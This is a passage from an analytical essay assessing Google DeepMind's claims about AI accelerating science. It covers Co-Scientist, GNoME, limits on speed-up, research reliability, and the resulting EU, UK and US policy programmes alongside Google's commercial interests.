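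None of these results shows whether AI can choose good questions of its own. Mathematicians had posed the Erdős, Unique Games and Riemann problems long before AI solved them, and OpenAI gave its model the roughly 4,000 open problems behind the October release.

Della Corte (2026), in *All the math we will not see*, doubts that AI can replace human mathematics. He imagines an AI system trained only on the mathematics of 1550 and suspects that few people would expect it to produce the abstract fields of the twentieth century. He argues that new mathematics also comes from sensory experience and practical needs, and that language models have almost none of either. But no mathematician of 1550 could have produced those fields either. They took many people several centuries to develop, so the thought experiment is weak evidence about whether AI could take the next step from today's mathematics.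 His worry that everyone will use similar tools and produce more uniform mathematics is more persuasive, and DeepMind's essay raises a version of it.

### Hypotheses and crystals

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. DeepMind's best-known attempt to help laboratory scientists is Co-Scientist, an AI agent (a system built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out). Its subagents propose hypotheses, criticise and rank them, and improve the best ones.

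In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London gave Co-Scientist a question his team had worked on for most of a decade. Certain mobile pieces of DNA help spread antibiotic resistance, and the team wanted to know how they get into so many species of bacteria. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five explanations. The top one matched the team's unpublished answer, that the DNA picks up tails from viruses and uses them to enter new hosts.

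The team had already published part of the answer in a 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA steal viral tails. Co-Scientist had access to that paper. At the time the researchers thought the tails came only from viruses infecting the same cell, and they later learned that loose tails outside the cell also work. Penadés himself said that everything was already published "but in different bits" and that the system had put it together, which makes the result a useful kind of interpolation.

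Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* shows that the team had also chosen a question it had already explored. Google DeepMind says that having the idea at the start would have saved years. It might have, but the team would still have needed experiments to confirm it. A fairer test is under way, because the researchers have begun to work on one of the other four explanations, which was new to them.

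Gary Peltz of Stanford University ran a test whose outcome nobody knew in advance. He looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, choosing two candidates himself and taking three from Co-Scientist. In tests on human liver cells, neither of his own drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that one of them, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring.

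The comparison is too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If two of the five drugs were going to work and the drugs had been divided between the two lists at random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three in 3 of the 10 possible arrangements, or 30% of the time. Peltz had also narrowed the system's search by asking for treatments that act on epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that alter the activity of genes but not their sequence, according to PsyPost's *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*. DeepLearning.AI's *AI co-scientist* says that experts picked the three drugs from 15 of the system's top proposals, which would mean that people did some of the choosing.

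The two drugs were not unique, either. The published study, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), tested 25 drugs and found that three already known to act against fibrosis worked as well. Co-Scientist found two promising leads, but no trial has yet shown that they help patients with fibrosis.

DeepMind's materials project, GNoME, has predicted far more materials than researchers have tested. It predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which simulations suggest 380,000 are stable at low temperatures. Stable here means the atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other known compounds. A crystal can meet that condition and still be impossible to make, barely different from a known material, or useless.

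The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that a sample of 250 compounds was "mostly junk". They add that a robotic laboratory reportedly made 41 new materials, but critics found that it had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

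In GNoME's defence, its developers reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This shows that the simulations can pick out real materials. It doesn't answer the complaint about novelty and usefulness, and 736 is only about 0.2% of 380,000. In 2025 *Nature* still ran a feature under the headline *AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?*

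### Cheap ideas and scarce tests

By July 2026 DeepMind had drawn a similar lesson. Its *Conjecture Machines* argues that agents have made ideas abundant and fairly cheap to produce, while testing them remains slow and costly. An agent can propose a gene that might reverse ageing in cells, but someone still has to grow the cells to test it. Automated laboratories may help, although they are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. DeepMind sells AI and benefits when people spend more on using it, but here it is describing a limit of its own products.

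A formula known as Amdahl's law shows how much the limit matters. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

| Share of the work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Fully automating half the work only doubles the pace. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026), Blekhman uses the argument in the first row against the wider claim that AI will soon accelerate science. He does not name the essay. If reading papers and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, speeding them up a hundredfold shortens the project by less than 5%. In biomedicine, most of the time goes to other tasks. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many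 months more.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To reach that speed, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that AI leaves the remaining work unchanged. Suppose that forming an idea takes 2 weeks, testing it takes 50, and one idea in ten works. A success then takes 520 weeks on average. Making the ideas instant saves only 20 weeks. But if AI produced better ideas, so that one in five worked, the average would fall to 260 weeks even if each test took as long as before. The quality of an agent's ideas therefore matters much more than how fast it produces them, so larger trials like Peltz's would be worth running.

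The formula also fails when AI removes the need for a step, as AlphaFold did for crystallographers who no longer need the solved structure of a related protein as a starting point. And it describes how long one project takes rather than how much a laboratory produces, since a laboratory can work on something else while it waits for a grant. Blekhman is probably right about most of biomedicine for now, but the argument doesn't apply to mathematics, where computers can also do much of the testing.

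### Prediction without understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), published before the essay, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett warned that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Scientists who rely on it may believe they understand more than they do. Researchers in a field may also come to favour the questions their tools can answer, and mistake those for all the questions worth asking.

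Griffin and colleagues take this worry seriously, and cite a survey in which scientists said the biggest risk of AI in science was reliance on pattern matching at the expense of understanding. They reply that useful results, such as drugs, have often come before understanding, and that researchers can sometimes extract understanding from a model. DeepMind researchers did this with AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human. They used a second AI system to identify concepts behind its unusual moves, then taught those concepts to human experts.

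This shows that people can learn from an opaque system, but chess is an easy case. Its rules are complete, and a program can play out a position to check whether a concept leads to better moves. A biologist who extracts a concept from a protein model has to test it in the laboratory.

The essay has a stronger example from biology. AlphaFold had predicted so many structures that one group could search for proteins by shape instead of sequence. The group found an ancient member of the Cas13 family, which may be useful for editing RNA. The discovery challenged earlier assumptions about how the family evolved, so a tool that only predicts led people to a better explanation. The essay also reports that building more prior knowledge into AlphaFold made its predictions worse, which suggests that making a model easier to interpret may make it less accurate.

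Mathematics now provides the clearest case of knowledge without understanding. Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not yet why. Alpöge released no readable paper, explaining, according to Torres, that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who saw the product of mathematics as "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, most of the work on the proof remains to be done.

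AI can help with that work too. When Moshkovitz couldn't follow part of the Unique Games proof, she asked an OpenAI model to state its main claims, and the model assembled them from passages scattered through the paper. Messeri and Crockett would presumably ask whether a mathematician helped this way understands the proof or only feels that she does. One test is whether she can use the proof's ideas on a different problem.

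### Errors and a flood of papers

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about reliability. Their main example is leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training. If scans of the same patients appear in both the training set and the test set, for example, a model trained to detect a disease can score well by recognising the patients, but fail in a new hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor counted about 650 affected papers in 30 fields. In one line of research, researchers claimed to predict civil wars with well over 90% accuracy, but Narayanan and Kapoor traced the result to leakage.

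The count leaves out sound papers, so it doesn't give an error rate. But they also report that in many fields, systematic searches for leakage find it in most of the studies sampled. They think hype makes the problem worse, because scientists who expect AI to succeed don't question a surprisingly good result. Their post came out before the essay and criticises AI-based science in general.

The essay concedes that AI research has bad habits and that language models invent citations. Its remedies are checklists of good practice, models that ground their answers in trusted sources, and tools that detect errors, such as the image checker that the *Science* journals have tried. Narayanan and Kapoor also support checklists and helped write one with 32 items. They say that researchers can avoid most of these errors if they know what to look for, but doubt that checklists will do much unless scientists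 also become more sceptical. The essay gives no evidence that its remedies have yet reduced errors overall, so its claim of a net benefit for reliability is unproven.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI may slow science by increasing the number of papers without increasing progress. They share the essay's premise that progress has failed to keep up with the growth of research, so the mixed evidence for a slowdown weakens both arguments. Their prediction about the number of papers is better supported. Google DeepMind itself says that scientists now use AI to write ever more papers and grant applications, and that reviewers struggle to identify the important ones. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate an entire output, and that it can take an expert to notice. DeepMind proposes giving reviewers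 AI agents, starting with tasks such as detecting errors. That could save reviewers time, but only if the agents miss few serious mistakes and raise few false alarms.

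## The essay's four policy proposals and what governments did

In the last part of the essay, Griffin and colleagues tell governments to carry out existing good ideas, such as spending more on research and creating a body to advise on computing power. They add four proposals of their own: a public search for the most important problems AI could solve, an international effort to find and fill gaps in scientific data, AI training for science students, and faster research on how scientists use AI. The European Union, Britain and the United States have since adopted programmes for AI in science that overlap with these proposals.

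### Three programmes in seven weeks

The essay's remark that no country had a comprehensive strategy was out of date about a year later. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) came out on 8 October. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), with 15 actions, followed on 20 November. Four days later President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), an order requiring the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of federal data, computers and AI models.

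| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sum announced | €107 million for a pilot | Up to £137 million | $293 million in the first funding call |
| Data | Pooled through a virtual institute | New protein data and a health data service | Federal datasets, then those of partners |
| Training | Talent pooled through the same institute | Specialist training at universities | Competitive fellowships, internships and apprenticeships |

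The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show who spends most. The European money goes to RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing power, data, talent and research funding, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science*. Britain's £137 million is part of a £2 billion investment in AI between 2026 and 2030, and UKRI, the main public research funder, separately lists up to £250 million for cloud computing. The American order itself provided no money, and its funding programmes depend on what Congress appropriates.

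The British strategy comes closest to being comprehensive, since it covers data, computing, interdisciplinary teams and automated laboratories as well as specific goals. The Genesis Mission has the longest list of problems to solve, but the energy department leads it and none of the problems' titles mentions medicine or health.

No document shows that the essay influenced any of the three. The American order doesn't mention it. Other organisations wanted similar things. For example, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called for a detailed British plan for AI in scientific discovery. Kohli and Lue's *Google DeepMind Supports U.S. Department of Energy on Genesis* welcomes the American programme with phrases from the essay, including "a new golden age of discovery", but that only shows DeepMind describing the policy in its own terms. The essay's clearest influence is on another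 company document, Google's *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (2025), which says that it builds on the essay.

### Hilbert's problems and the Genesis list

Griffin and colleagues wanted policymakers, AI laboratories and funders to issue a public call for the "Hilbert problems" of AI in science. The name refers to 23 unsolved problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900, which shaped much of the next century's mathematics. Anyone submitting a problem would explain why it matters, why it suits AI, why others may neglect it, what data are missing and how to measure progress in the near term. A major global fund would pay for work on the problems. The best ideas would also become competitions, including an Olympiad for young people, with their own datasets and benchmarks.

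Hilbert's list is only a partial precedent. He chose the problems himself, and they came with no fund, data or benchmark. Mathematicians could manage without these because a proof settles a problem and costs little to attempt. The Riemann hypothesis, eighth on his list, inspired a great deal of mathematics while it stayed open, until Alpöge released his AI-assisted proof in November 2026. In biology or fusion, a team needs data to train a model and a test to tell whether the model is improving. The protein competition CASP is therefore a better precedent, and the benchmarks are probably a more valuable part of the proposal than the list.

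The essay suggested launching its call for scientific problems at an event such as the AI Action Summit in Paris. That summit, in February 2025, led to a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI and a new foundation for AI in the public interest. There is no sign that it led to such a call or to a global fund to solve the problems.

The nearest equivalent is the US Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, which lists 26 challenges. The Genesis order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20. Each entry in the department's list describes the problem, how AI could help, why the department is well placed to act and what the country would gain. The essay called for details of missing data, whether others are neglecting the problem and how to measure progress, but the entries have no headings for these. Some entries do include targets.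 Those for nuclear power are to make work on new reactors at least twice as fast and to cut operating costs by more than half.

Officials drew up the list, which *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) describes as a set of challenges for the national laboratories. Nine of the 26 titles contain the word "nuclear", and another concerns the construction and operation of buildings. "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" might qualify as a Hilbert-style problem, but most of the others are national goals that require some science.

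The funding is more open than the list. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) invited teams from laboratories, companies and universities to apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, or $6 million to $15 million over three years. These are ordinary research grants, unlike a competition such as CASP, where every team attempts the same task and outsiders can see whose method works best. The order does direct agencies to launch coordinated funding or prize competitions if money is available.

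Britain has chosen fewer problems and set a more specific target. techUK's *UK government launches AI for Science Strategy* reports that the first "mission" aims, by 2030, to develop drugs within 100 days to the point where they are ready for clinical trials, and that the government planned to choose more missions in 2026. It will be fairly easy to tell whether Britain has met this target, but the target excludes the trials themselves, which take years. The essay's first proposal has therefore come about in part, since governments have drawn up separate national lists but without the public call or the global fund.

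### Finding the missing data

Griffin and colleagues argue that most scientific data are uncollected, incomplete or inaccessible, so nobody can train a model on them. They propose an international network of data observatories with long-term funding. The observatories would run data stocktakes, which are rapid expert surveys of the datasets a field has, can't access or lacks. Governments would then make particular organisations accountable for acting on the results. The observatories could also plan new databases, such as one for laboratory results that researchers now discard, and public funders could require grant holders to deposit those results.

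The essay's examples show that requiring scientists to deposit data isn't enough. Journals require biologists to deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and professional curators there developed standards for the data, which gave DeepMind unusually good data for training AlphaFold. Many geneticists also have to deposit raw sequences in the Sequence Read Archive, but its standards are inconsistent, so other researchers often have to reprocess the data before combining them. Curators also have to be paid every year, and that kind of funding is harder to announce than a new database.

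Some of the Google DeepMind staff who worked on *Conjecture Machines*, a July 2026 essay on AI agents, recently tried a stocktake themselves, asking human experts which datasets would be most worth funding for fusion energy. Fusion was an obvious candidate because Griffin and colleagues had complained that decades of data from publicly funded experiments were unavailable to scientists. A company can point out such a gap but can't make a public laboratory release its data, so the proposal's demand for accountability matters, and only governments can meet it.

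The Genesis order partly provides for such a stocktake. It gave the energy secretary 120 days to identify data and models for the mission and to plan how to digitise them and track their origins, and it requires a yearly progress report to the president. But the secretary's task was mainly to bring together data that agencies, universities and companies already hold, whereas a stocktake would also identify data that nobody has collected.

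Some of the projects do create new data. In October 2026 the Department of Energy added 12 three-year projects worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One, led by the University of California San Diego, will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can learn from it. In Britain the OpenBind consortium is receiving £8 million to produce structures of proteins with other molecules attached. This is a good choice because drug designers often need those structures and AlphaFold 2 rarely supplies them.

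Governments are therefore paying for data, but none of the three programmes includes the international network. The American programme may even hinder one. Its order calls for strict vetting of outside users and compliance with export controls, and asks officials to seek international collaboration only "to the extent appropriate".

### Training students and learning what works

The third proposal is that every postgraduate science student should be able to take an introductory course on using AI in science, much as they now learn basic statistics. More advanced courses would teach scientists to adapt models to their own data and to check for leakage, the error that Narayanan and Kapoor found in hundreds of papers. Griffin and colleagues also wanted AI in secondary-school science and new degrees that combine AI with another discipline.

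Governments have done less than this. The American fellowships, internships and apprenticeships are competitive, so they will reach only the students who win places. The *AI for science strategy UK universities' joint statement*, published by the science ministry (DSIT), says that British universities are already delivering specialist training, but this is some way from a course for everyone.

The proposal may also need updating. DeepMind now warns that AI agents could "de-skill" young scientists before they have the judgement to use them well, and suggests that graduate training may need periods without agents. An introductory course on using AI wouldn't solve that problem and might make it worse.

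In their fourth proposal, Griffin and colleagues called for rapid studies of which scientists use AI best, what holds the others back, and whether AI is helping or harming creativity and reliability. Policymakers have little evidence on these questions, and economists can take years to answer them. Griffin and colleagues also wanted governments to try new kinds of institution, such as the focused research organisation, which takes on a specific problem that is too large for academia and not profitable enough for industry. The group expanding the proof-checking language Lean is one example, and it looks like a good investment now that so many AI proofs depend on Lean.

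Much of the evidence since then has come from academics studying AlphaFold, sometimes with DeepMind's support. The Genesis Mission could produce more, but its goal is vague. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) gives the goal as doubling America's scientific productivity. Kohli and Narain (2026), in *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery*, describe it as doubling the pace of discovery within a decade, which would take growth of 7.2% a year. Neither announcement specifies a measure. If progress is measured in papers, AI could double output without scientists learning much more.

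The annual reports must cover publications, prototypes and "measurable scientific advances", but without a comparison group they can't show how much would have happened without the funding. The first funding round drew the largest response in the department's history, so there were plenty of unsuccessful applicants to compare with the winners. If officials chose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally, later rounds could provide the randomised evidence that studies of AlphaFold lack.

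Genesis mostly funds established institutions. Universities and national laboratories lead 255 of the 278 projects chosen in July 2026, and nonprofit organisations lead four. IFP, an American think tank, wants bigger changes. It argues that small grants to individual university researchers are poorly suited to AI-driven science, which needs more computing power than universities have. It also argues that waits of up to 20 months for a grant will become a bigger problem as AI speeds up the rest of research. RAISE is at least a new form of organisation, but it is too early to judge it.

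### What DeepMind asked for in 2026

DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* sets out four different priorities: access to AI agents, data that agents can use, facilities for testing the agents' ideas, and help for peer reviewers. It treats training and new institutions as things governments are already working on, and it doesn't mention the global fund or the Hilbert problems.

On access, DeepMind compares agents to supercomputers, which governments have long provided for scientists. It wants researchers to choose their own tools without complicated procurement, and it expects laboratories' total spending on agents to rise even as each unit of capability gets cheaper. Governments would have to decide whether to increase existing budgets or start new programmes. Data would need good documentation and software interfaces that agents can use. DeepMind cites OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers secure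 access to health data, as a model for the access agents will need to sensitive records.

DeepMind says agents produce ideas faster than laboratories can test them, so it asks for more testing facilities. It suggests that public laboratories rent out bench space or equipment time, and that governments build automated laboratories. It cites $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a national network, and Britain's £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. The two figures aren't equivalent, because the British facility already exists. Automated laboratories are also among the 26 Genesis challenges, and the order gave the energy secretary 240 days to review what robotic laboratories the government has.

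DeepMind recommends running such laboratories as shared facilities, like those at the American national laboratories. This seems sensible, because few universities could afford their own or keep one busy.

For peer review, DeepMind suggests that scientists publish short records of the prompts and outputs behind their main findings. It also notes that Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted grant applicants, now that good writing is a weaker sign of a good proposal. DeepMind acknowledges that interviews cost more and may favour experienced researchers.

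### Advice from a supplier

Google, DeepMind's parent company, sells much of what these policies would pay for. In July 2026 it committed $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units companies use to bill for using a model) to researchers in the Genesis Mission. It is also giving tens of thousands of people at the national laboratories a year's access to a government version of Gemini. Pushmeet Kohli, who co-wrote the essay, announced both offers as a vice president of DeepMind and chief scientist of Google Cloud.

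The credits probably cost Google less than $40 million to provide, and laboratories that build their work around Gemini will have a reason to keep paying when the year ends. But Google has competition, since the energy department signed agreements with 24 organisations.

Google's policy framework shows how easily advice about science can grow into a wider commercial agenda. It adds copyright rules that let companies train AI on publicly available material, privacy laws that give weight to AI's benefits, fewer barriers to moving data across borders, and more government purchasing of AI. Some of this would help scientists, but it would also help any company that trains general-purpose models. Google also wants rules that make it easier to switch cloud providers. These would protect researchers from being locked in to one provider, and they would suit Google, which has larger rivals in cloud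 computing.

In PoliticsHome's *How artificial intelligence can transform the UK’s leadership of scientific discovery*, Kohli urged Britain to set grand challenges, build datasets and train researchers, which are the essay's first three proposals. He left out the fourth, which would test whether AI is helping. The opinion article's short length may explain the omission, but the fourth proposal also offers the least to an AI supplier.

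There are still good reasons to take the advice seriously. DeepMind is one of the few organisations to have taken an AI system from the choice of a problem to use by more than two million people, and its staff saw how much AlphaFold depended on well-curated public data. Better public datasets would also help Google's competitors. IFP, which has no AI models to sell, likewise argues that markets produce too little work of broad public value, such as replicating studies or testing treatments that nobody can patent, and that government agencies hold useful data that go unused. The Tony Blair Institute also found that many scientists lack training in AI, though it is less independent than IFP because it has received large donations from Larry Ellison, co-founder of the cloud company Oracle.

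One reason to discount the advice is hype. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that inflated expectations make scientists less careful. They are writing about AI-based science in general, not DeepMind's policy agenda, but a company with products to sell has an obvious reason to raise expectations. It will also tend to notice the problems its tools can solve. A large fund for problems that suit AI would draw researchers towards them, and Hao and his co-authors found that AI tools already narrow science's focus. Griffin and colleagues recognise this danger when they discuss creativity, and recommend continued support for exploratory research and research without AI, but they didn't include that safeguard in their four proposals.

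The advice deserves more skepticism where Google would gain from the spending. Curated public data and independent studies would be worth funding regardless of DeepMind's commercial interests. Public spending on agents would go largely to Google and its competitors, so governments should first pay for independent comparisons of what different agents can do. DeepMind says scientists need such evaluations.
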